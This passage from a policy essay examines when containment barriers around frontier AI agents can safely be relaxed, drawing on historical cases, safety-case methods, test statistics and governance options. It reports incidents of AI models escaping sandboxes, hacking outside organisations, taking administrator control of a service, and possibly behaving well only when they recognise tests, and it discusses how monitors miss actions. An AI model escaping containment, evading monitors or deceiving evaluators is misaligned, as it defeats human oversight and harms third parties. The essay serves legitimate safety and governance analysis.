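Results alone are a poor guide to whether a relaxation was sensible. No dangerous microbe came back from the Moon, so NASA could have dropped the quarantine before Apollo 11 without causing any harm. Fredrickson makes a similar point about Asilomar, which he thinks people should judge without using the later absence of accidents as evidence. It is fairer to ask what the people in charge knew and how they made the change:

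| | Recombinant DNA, from 1978 | Apollo crews, 1971 | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people measure the hazard? | Partly, by studying the bacteria | Partly, by testing samples | Yes, but AECL relied on a calculation |
| Did the hazard stay the same while they studied it? | Mostly | Yes | No, because AECL put old software in a new machine |
| Did they take small, reversible steps? | Yes | Yes | No |
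| Was the decision independent? | Partly | Partly | No |

AECL could have taken measurements earlier, but it trusted a figure that left out the part of the machine most likely to fail. The physicist in Tyler measured the overdose himself once he and the operator had worked out how to reproduce the fault, and AECL measured it within two days of the second accident.

Old evidence about a hazard remains useful if the hazard doesn't change. Researchers had grown E. coli K-12 since the 1920s, and conditions on the Moon had probably been the same for billions of years. AECL's software had also been in use for years, but only on machines with other protections.

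Relaxing containment in small steps limits the harm from a mistake, as long as people can reverse each step. NIH could raise the containment level for one type of experiment, and NASA could quarantine the next crew. But AECL had to redesign machines that hospitals were already using, and its safety review scheduled some hardware changes for as late as mid-1989.

Independence seems to be a matter of degree. NASA's quarantine committee included representatives of other departments, but NASA made the final decision. NIH allowed outsiders to challenge its reasoning in public. AECL could remove protections and dismiss accident reports without convincing anyone else, at least until regulators intervened.

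These are lessons from three cases of relaxation and one of a barrier that stayed, so they are suggestive rather than a tested rule.

### How AI differs

Writers on AI have made only some of these comparisons. Turchin modelled his layers of defence on nuclear power plants, and OpenAI compared its safety cases with those for nuclear power and aviation. In Rice University's article, Luis Campos, a historian of science, compares recombinant DNA with AI on the question of who gets a say in a powerful new technology. The parallels with Apollo and the Therac-25 are mine, and so is the use of these cases to judge when people should relax a barrier around AI.

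The clearest difference is that the hazard changes faster in AI. NIH's committee began work on its first major revision in January 1977, and the new rules took effect two years later. E. coli K-12 was still essentially the same organism at that point. An AI company may replace its best model several times in two years, and evidence about one model applies only partly to the next. A developer who relaxes a barrier for one model would therefore need new evidence before giving its successor the same access.

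AI systems may also behave differently when people test them. A capable model may be able to recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability until it is over. Lunar dust and the bacteria tested in mice could not do this, so good test results could be less reassuring than they were for NASA or NIH.

The other hazards don't look for ways out either. Bacteria evolve without planning. The Therac-25's error had no effect until an operator happened to type quickly. An AI system might search for such an error, use it repeatedly and tell other systems about it, as OpenAI's agents did with flaws in the package service. A low accident rate in ordinary use would then not reliably show how well the barrier would work against a system trying to cross it.

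In other respects, AI is easier to study. NASA had samples from only a few landing sites, but a developer can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions and record everything it does. The developer can also cut off network access within minutes, but this cannot recover a copy of the model that has already been transferred out.

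## What evidence would make it safe to relax a barrier?

Engineers in dangerous industries often justify such decisions with a safety case, an evidence-backed argument like the one OpenAI made for its September training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was one of the papers that proposed them for the most capable AI models.

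A company might have a research agent that answers questions about battery chemistry. The agent works in a sandbox with a stored copy of the web, and the company wants to let it read live pages because new papers appear every day. The agent would have no passwords, and a proxy would stop it from filling in forms, uploading files or posting messages.

Even this modest relaxation could cause harm. Page requests carry information out of the sandbox, and some badly built sites change a record when a visitor opens a link. The company therefore needs evidence that the access is read-only.

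### Writing the safety case

Combining the methods that Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, and Feakins and colleagues describe, the company would do roughly the following:

1. Decide what counts as part of the system. Here that would be the model, the sandbox, the proxy, the logs and the staff who answer alerts. The websites belong to the system's environment.
2. State the conditions of use, such as one version of the model, at most 20 copies, and public pages about chemistry, for 30 days.
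3. List the ways the agent could do harm. It might put private data into its requests, alter a website, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a page, or use a flaw in the proxy to get wider access.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and add safeguards.
5. Set an acceptable level of risk, and argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is below it.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers sometimes present evidence for a claim without arguing why it supports the claim. A test in which the proxy blocked all 500 forbidden requests is evidence, but the company still has to explain why those 500 resemble whatever the agent might send, including requests no tester thought of.

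Their broader criticism is that AI developers concentrate on the decision to release a model. An aircraft is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the argument that it is safe. For the research agent, the earlier choices include what its training rewarded and which servers its sandbox can reach. If the company writes the document only to approve a decision it has already made, safety engineers call the result "paper safety". AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model, which is another reason to start early.

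Long argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work. Safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe under particular conditions and when used as intended, without considering deliberate attacks. The live web changes every day and contains attackers, and the agent itself might look for a way out. The company can reduce this problem by first giving the agent access to only, say, 50 scientific publishers, but its safety argument must still cover attacks.

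A developer's main argument for relaxing a barrier can be that the agent is unable to do serious harm, that other safeguards would catch it if it tried, or that it can be trusted. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described versions of all three arguments in a 2024 paper on AI safety cases. A developer can combine them, and different evidence would refute each one.

### The agent could not do serious harm

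*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) outlines how to argue that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Most of the evidence comes from proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes a process in which evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm and then design tasks to estimate its ability to do so.

For the research agent, testers could build imitation websites, allow the same kinds of request as the proxy would, and ask the agent to break into them. If the agent fails even the easy tasks, the company can argue that it would also fail against real sites.

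Even many failures by the agent give that argument only limited support, and a single success would refute it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes only a lower bound on an agent's ability, because the agent might do more with better instructions, extra time or another tool.

If a company tests an agent offline and then relaxes the barrier, the agent gains live information that it didn't have during the tests. On 20 September, for example, OpenAI's model got mostly useless replies from a chatbot, but a better source of advice on getting around its sandbox might have made the model more dangerous than it appeared in offline tests. Companies should therefore include the kind of help an agent could find online in their tests.

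The inability argument no longer works for some models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that these models would be unable to do serious harm with a network connection.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also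 led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is a good reason to consider a model low-risk, but that reason weakens with each new model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt, and a 1% chance that the model could carry it out. If these are independent, the combined risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 2 in 100,000. If a successor had a 50% chance of being able to carry it out, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000, even if its aims and the safeguards stayed the same. The successor would probably also be better at avoiding the safeguards.

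A developer who relaxes a barrier because its AI system is unable to cause serious harm therefore needs to decide in advance which test result would show that this argument no longer holds, and to have better safeguards or evidence of alignment ready by then. Otherwise, the argument may fail when customers and staff already depend on the access that the relaxed barrier allows.

### Other safeguards would catch it

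Here the company assumes that the agent might misbehave and argues that other safeguards would prevent serious harm. It needs to test those safeguards against an agent that is trying to defeat them. Observing the agent's ordinary work is a poor substitute, because that work may never challenge the safeguards.

Suppose testers plant violations in the logs and the monitor catches 97 out of 100. A harmful plan with ten visible steps would almost certainly trigger an alert, if the monitor's misses are independent. A plan with one step would escape notice 3% of the time. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching slow, complicated attacks than a single request that contains a stolen password.

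The misses may not be independent, though. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions at OpenAI from being monitored. The 97% figure would not apply to those actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

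Speed matters as much as detection. OpenAI's research runs now have a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the September run, a person took up to 18 minutes to start reviewing the alert. Even if that person had ordered a stop immediately and the new mechanism had worked, the model could have had nearly 19 minutes online, enough time for thousands of page requests. No monitor can recall a message once it has been sent, so the company with the chemistry agent should keep secrets out of the sandbox.

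A safeguard may also work well in one setting and be absent from another. On 20 July, OpenAI said it had restored limited staff access to a model that had previously got around its sandbox. It had added new safeguards and replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The next day, it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test where it had deliberately left those safeguards off. The replay results may have been good evidence about staff use, but they did not apply to a test run without the safeguards.

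### The agent can be trusted

A trust argument is the claim that the agent would not try to do harm, even though it could and the safeguards might miss the attempt. Evidence could include the agent's behaviour in varied tests, measurements of its internal activity, and a record of what its training rewarded. The training record matters because rewarding a model for cheating can teach it habits that appear later in other tasks.

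A serious unexplained violation should rule out relaxing a barrier, at least until someone finds the cause. OpenAI's decision to abandon the model from the September run fits this rule, since penalties in training had not prevented the behaviour.

Trusting the agent's aims also doesn't protect against attackers. An agent that aims to help its user may mistake a planted instruction for part of the job and follow it. Reading live pages would expose the chemistry agent to many more such instructions, so the argument for trusting it needs tests on pages that contain them.

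All this makes trust the hardest argument to establish, but developers will probably need it more as models improve. If a model can find unknown flaws, developers have weaker grounds for claiming either that it is unable to do harm or that its enclosure will hold.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the company runs the chemistry agent 300 times on an imitation of the live web without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

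For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The real rate could be zero, but if it were higher than 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

That may be enough for a harmless failure such as misreading a paper. But if the 20 copies of the agent perform 2,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 1% means 20 failures a day. The table gives the evidence needed for lower rates:

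| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 2,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3.6 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 4 years |

If the series includes a single failure, the company would need about 475 runs instead of 300 to support a bound of 1%.

Some failures are common enough for a small test to find, but a small test can still miss them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models in the summer of 2026. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. If each run had the same chance of this, testers who stopped after ten runs would have seen no such action about 43% of the time.

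The 3/*n* calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble later use, and that testers notice every failure. Thirty repetitions of the same ten tasks are much weaker evidence than 300 different tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says that test results support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set. The company could not use a test on chemistry papers to predict how the agent would behave on a page designed to deceive it.

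If testers notice only half the failures, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%. Missed failures are a realistic concern. Reuters reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

Testing on this scale is also expensive. Zinner quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying he would not be surprised if proper testing increased the computing power needed to develop a model tenfold. Nvidia sells that computing power, but the arithmetic partly supports his view. Even a tenfold increase might not be enough to test for very rare catastrophes. A developer would then have to rely more on the design, for example by proving that the proxy cannot pass certain requests.

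### Why behaviour may change when the barrier goes

As with the Therac-20, a clean record behind a barrier may be due to the barrier. The chemistry agent has never sent a private document to a stranger, but its sandbox gives it no way to do so.

Testers can give an agent opportunities to misbehave, such as a fake password in a file or an imitation website with an obvious security flaw. If the agent leaves these alone, that is better evidence than a clean record from a test where it had no chance to misbehave. But live sites offer more varied temptations and obstacles than imitations do, and some failures may appear only after days of work.

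Test recognition is a deeper problem, because a model that realises it is being tested can behave well just for the test. It might do so because it has a plan of its own or because its training taught it what evaluators reward. Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 30 of 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is about 10%, not 1%. If it recognises 99% of tests, only three runs are informative, and the bound is 63%.

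A model that recognizes a test is not necessarily deceptive, because a reliable model may notice the test and behave as it would anywhere else. But a deceptive model that behaves well only when it notices a test can produce the same results. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes this ambiguity in AISI's replay of its incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often than the one in the original incident, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have been better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

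A developer can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, though the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Making the tests more realistic also helps. Penalising the model for mentioning tests would be a poor solution, since it might learn only to stop mentioning them.

Cautious use on live websites avoids some of these problems because the situation is real, and it provides the best evidence. But it also exposes real people to the agent's mistakes, so a developer needs fairly good evidence before starting. The developer can get around this by keeping the early exposure very small.

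### The restarts of 2026

OpenAI published guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September 2026, eight days after the run in which a model reached the internet. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from a Chinese financial news site. They therefore rely on trust and safeguards more than on inability, which makes sense for models as capable as OpenAI's. Several of the requirements are specific:

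- Staff repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.
- The company stores records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
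- If a new problem, such as a software flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report is probably the best protection against safety that exists only on paper, because someone has to look for reasons the argument might be wrong. But the guidelines, as 卜 summarises them, do not specify what failure rate the monitoring must achieve or how many attacks the sandbox must survive, so two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough.

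OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing guidelines that it was still putting into practice. It announced the restart on 23 October. Some of the evidence for it was good:

| What the guidelines ask for | What is known about the restart |
|---|---|
| Containment in several layers, with regular attacks to find flaws | OpenAI barred internet access, had agents attack the sandboxes, and fixed the unknown flaws they found |
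| Monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour | OpenAI said it had patched gaps in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | OpenAI described an automatic stop for models that reach the internet in November, seven weeks after the restart |

The public record is weakest on the automatic stop that failed. In its report on the September run, OpenAI promised two independent layers of blocking for the network route and tests of the new alerts, but Zinner notes that it was much less specific about repairing the stop. OpenAI may have fixed and tested the stop before 1 October, but an outsider could not confirm that from the report.

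KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training behind a tighter barrier and also resumed internal use of its most advanced models. Evidence good enough to resume work offline would not be enough to restore the same models' internet access, because keeping them offline was the main safeguard.

AISI followed a clearer sequence. After its incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It reported on the changes on 1 October, 58 days after publishing the promise, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

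- tighter controls on internet access
- real-time monitoring of evaluations as they run
- a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations and their environments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI then resumed most of its evaluations and described the changes as one phase of a longer effort.

Anyone could compare what AISI had promised with what it said it had done. However, the conditions listed work to complete and did not require any particular result. For example, "real-time monitoring" could mean a monitor that catches 99% of violations or one that catches 60%. A stronger condition would require the monitor to raise an alert within five minutes for at least 95 of 100 planted violations, including some that its designers have never seen.

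### Conditions a developer can test

The company with the chemistry agent could turn these lessons into pass-or-fail conditions. The numbers below are illustrative, and a more dangerous agent would need stricter ones.

A barrier can be relaxed in small, reversible steps. The agent might begin with five copies and access to 50 scientific publishers, then move to 20 copies and 5,000 sites, and only later to any public page. Each stage could require 3,000 varied runs without a serious violation, which would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for evidence of alignment on smaller runs.

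Reversing a step may take more than closing the connection. If the model is still learning, what it reads may change it permanently, so the company should keep a copy of the model from before the step.

Before opening the connection, the company should list the layers that would still prevent harm if the proxy failed completely, such as a sandbox without credentials, a limit on outgoing data and a monitor on a separate machine. Testers can then disable the proxy in an offline imitation of the system and check whether the other layers hold. They should also look for anything that could make two layers fail together, such as a shared server, password or software library.

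**The company should show that it can stop live runs** by holding drills without warning the staff on duty, including at night and when nobody answers the alert. Sixty successes in 60 drills would support a failure rate below about 5%. That still leaves a sizeable chance of failure, so live access should also expire every day unless someone renews it, like an expiring chip licence. The agent would then go offline if an alert failed or an employee was distracted.

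**Triggers for restoring the barrier.** The company should write these down before the step, while nobody depends on the new access. They could include the following:

- The agent reaches a site or uses a function outside the permitted set.
- Nobody answers a high-priority alert within 30 minutes.
- The logs have a gap that nobody can explain.
- The company changes the model, its tools or its tasks.
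- A capability test passes the level at which the inability argument ends.
- Someone finds a serious flaw in software that the barrier depends on.

The last trigger can apply even when the company and its agent have changed nothing. While testing its defences before the October restart, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Programmers had fixed the error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. A proxy that unpacks web pages could have used the flawed version for months and still passed every test.

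When a trigger occurs, the company should restore the barrier first and investigate afterwards, because staff who must prove an alert is serious before they act will usually act late. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

No list of triggers can be complete. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers should expect some outcomes from frontier AI that nobody could have anticipated, so a list of warning signs may have fatal gaps. The company could add a general trigger for any behaviour that staff cannot explain within, say, an hour. But at 2,000 runs a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would take the agent offline about twice a day, and staff would soon want to weaken the rule. The company should measure the false-alarm rate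 offline and reduce it before giving the agent live access.

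## Who decides when a barrier comes down, and who should?

At present, developers nearly always judge for themselves whether they have met their conditions for relaxing a barrier. OpenAI approved its own return to frontier training on 1 October 2026. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations on its own authority and can presumably restore it the same way. Even AISI, a government body, decided for itself when to resume its cyber tests.

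### How companies decide now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

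OpenAI applied this policy in August. After concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, it paused the internal work that did not meet its new security controls, according to its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but the announcement did not give them a say in when the paused work could resume.

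OpenAI's safety, security and research teams can pause a run after a serious alert, but the company has said less about who can restart one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not mention an approver from outside the company.

Managers have some oversight above them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the review of the incident had outside advisers and oversight from the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors can overrule managers, but they are responsible for the same organisation and probably get most of their information from its staff.

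Other companies' policies are vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median score was 21% for risk treatment, the category that included containment, defined as security against a model being stolen or copying itself out. A company that matched the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unreachable standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

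Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major actions like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what companies had written by 2025, so a company with excellent sandboxes could still score badly. But outsiders can hold a company to its written commitments, and new laws rely on them.

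### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear.

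SB 53 makes a barrier enforceable only if the company has promised it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, says that the company runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. "By default" allows exceptions, and the package service that agents used in July was arguably one. OpenAI can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons within 30 days.

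The framework is also limited in scope. It covers severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The clause about getting around oversight might have applied, but that is open to legal dispute.

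The EU AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, OpenAI has committed to reassess a model and update its report if changes in how it uses the model, or connects it to its own systems, materially increase the risk. This commitment could apply when OpenAI relaxes a barrier, but the company carries out the assessment itself and does not have to wait for anyone's permission.

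The main US federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

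The government has also compelled companies to restrict access to their models. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that customers did not get them back until 1 July. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found similar capabilities in it.

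These federal measures concerned who could use finished models. While Anthropic's models were off the market, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the package service inside the company's research environment. The measures did not require anyone to review the barrier the agents were getting through.

| Rule | Released models | Barriers during training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Reports on internal risk, and barriers only if the developer has promised them |
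| EU AI Act and code of practice | Covered | Security commitments and updated reports for models under the Act, but no approval |
| US voluntary framework | Government access before release | Not covered |
| Export controls in June 2026 | Government blocked access | Not used for this |

So a developer can usually connect an unreleased model to the live internet without asking any government.

### The developer's incentives

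A developer gets most of the benefit from relaxing a barrier, while other people may suffer much of the harm. Suppose live access for an unreleased model is worth $100 million to its developer and carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs $20 billion. If the developer would pay only $2 billion of that, its expected gain is $100 million − 0.01 × $2 billion, or $80 million, so it would expect to profit from opening the barrier even if it understood the risk perfectly. For everyone together, including the developer, the expected loss is 0.01 × $20 billion − $100 million, or $100 million.

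In practice nobody knows the risk that precisely, so the developer's interests can influence its judgement more. OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy in August while a significant number of research jobs were waiting for clearance, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In July it had dissolved the team responsible for that policy, in what it called streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to want its research running again, though this does not show that anyone made a bad decision.

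Developers know their systems best, can act within minutes, and lose money and reputation when something goes wrong. These are good reasons to let their staff stop anything at any time, but weaker reasons to let the company decide alone when to start again.

Competition makes the problem worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead companies to collectively weaken their standards. If one company gives its agents more access, a second can do the same and claim to have added little risk because the first company's agents already pose it. The first can then justify its own agents' access by pointing to the second's.

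In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is following the same rules. Pachocki made a similar point about coordination "across labs and across countries" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

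### Outside approval

The most direct remedy is to require a developer to get outside approval before it relaxes a barrier or restarts work after an escape. An outside body would read the safety case, run its own tests, and approve or refuse the request. Zinner notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who regards containment failures as ordinary engineering problems, already welcomes outside auditors. Whether auditors would see the evidence before a company decides or only afterwards remains unsettled.

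An approver's judgment depends on evidence, and the developer holds most of it. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) states that the US government has a "limited view" of what frontier models can do, and urges the Trump administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors. The investigators who did get access to OpenAI depended on its cooperation. METR (2026) thanked the company for sharing broader datasets and said this greatly strengthened its report. Another company could have shared less, and a developer that expects a refusal has a reason to withhold evidence. An approver would therefore need a legal right to see logs, question staff and choose its own tests.

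Another objection is that outside approval would be too slow. After July, OpenAI worked through its paused research jobs individually, and an agency that had to approve every such job would soon become a bottleneck. It might also start approving requests without reading them properly. A narrower rule would be more practical. The developer could decide on small, reversible steps and report them, and would need approval only for a short list of larger ones, such as:

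- giving an unreleased model with Critical cyber capabilities its first live internet access
- restarting training after a model has escaped
- letting a model change its own monitors or training

The list would probably cover a few decisions a year at each company. A developer might try to avoid it by splitting a large step into many small ones, so the rule would have to count the total access a model has gained.

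Independence is also hard to achieve, because few people outside the companies can judge this kind of evidence, and some of them have worked for a developer or hope to. An AI regulator could add members of the public to its committees and publish the reasons for its decisions, as NIH did for recombinant DNA, but those members would still need technical staff to explain the logs.

### A second key

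A developer could ignore a legal requirement to get approval before opening a barrier. To build that requirement into the barrier, the developer and another body could each hold a cryptographic key. The barrier would open only if both had signed the change, but either could close it alone.

If the developer and the second key-holder each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe requests, and their judgements are independent, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But the key-holder may rely on the developer's own test results. If misleading results fool both of them in half of the cases where the developer is wrong, they let through 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%, which halves the benefit of the second approval. Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe requests: if each of them independently refuses 10%, together they refuse 19%.

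A second key is also easy to get around if the barrier is software on the developer's own machines. Engineers who control the network could connect another cable or rebuild the sandbox without the lock. The key would then mainly help expose cheating, because a developer could not claim to have opened the barrier by accident. A stronger version would need tamper-resistant hardware and inspections.

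The more serious worry is that if a government holds the second key, officials could delay a company that has criticised them or favour one that has not. This is also the main problem with signing keys for chips. The export controls of June 2026 show why people worry about this. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives and technical leaders asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models and called for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future. They objected to the restrictions even though they agreed that the models were good at finding software flaws.

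Rules can limit this power. The key-holder could be required to answer within 14 days and give written reasons for any refusal, which the developer could appeal to an independent panel. The barrier should stay closed if no answer comes, since otherwise an overworked agency would approve requests by missing the deadline. But the agency could then refuse a request by not answering it, so the developer also needs a right to appeal delays. Dividing the second key among several bodies would make abuse harder, but it would also slow decisions.

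A private key-holder would not remove the problem. An auditing firm that the developer pays might lose the contract if it refused too often. A rival company would have the technical skill but would gain from every refusal.

### Who has to prove what

The decision often depends on the default when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer considers ten requests for more access, and the evidence clearly supports two, counts clearly against two and is ambiguous for the other six. The developer grants eight requests if it may relax a barrier unless somebody shows that doing so is dangerous, but only two if it must keep the barrier unless somebody justifies removing it.

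Zinner applies an argument by the journalist Ezra Klein to this choice. Klein wants AI companies to show that AI that can improve itself is safe before they pursue it. Similarly, a company that wants to restart its system after a failure would have to show that it can now control the system. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. That seems right, because outsiders can hardly prove that a system is dangerous if they cannot examine it.

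The usual objection to a strict rule is that it could keep a barrier in place forever, because some of the evidence needed to remove the barrier comes only from relaxing it. Small trials partly solve this problem. For example, a developer could justify giving an AI system access to 50 permitted sites for 30 days long before it could justify access to the whole web.

A government would also have to decide where to start applying such a rule. Customers' agents already have live access, so applying the rule to everything would mean ordering companies to withdraw popular products, while exempting existing access would reward whoever had connected their systems earliest. Starting with unreleased models and new kinds of access would be simpler.

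### Permissions that expire

An agent's access to the live web could expire every 30 days, like a time-limited chip licence, so that the barrier returns if nobody remembers to renew it. Expiring permissions suit AI better than most technologies because a developer may have changed the model, its tools or its tasks by the time the permission runs out.

Renewals can become a formality, though. A company with 20 such permissions would need about 240 renewals a year, or roughly one per working day. With 500 permissions, it would need 6,000 a year, or 24 per working day. Staff would probably stop reading them closely, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did.

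A company could reduce this problem by varying how long permissions last. Read-only access to a few scientific sites might last a year, while access to a monitor's settings might last a day. The company could also require whoever renews a permission to cite new evidence, such as what the agent did with the access and what its sandbox blocked. The person who renews a permission should not be the one who first granted it, because people are reluctant to admit their mistakes.

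Expiry also puts pressure on reviewers to renew access. Once customers or researchers depend on the access, a lapse interrupts their work, and they blame the reviewer. A developer that wants reviewers to be able to refuse has to keep a slower offline alternative running.

### The researchers' letter and public reporting

On 13 October 2026, an international group of scientists asked for stricter isolation and a new body to oversee it. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 420 signatories, many of them security researchers. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026) mentions further incidents known by then. In one, a Meta model reached the internet by itself and hacked another company. Google had also confirmed that its Gemini model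 hacked three companies during a test.

The letter makes three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately and "initially default to airgapping".
- An international body should set standards for arrangements that allow more access than an air gap does, and keep a record of containment failures.
- Developers should have to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

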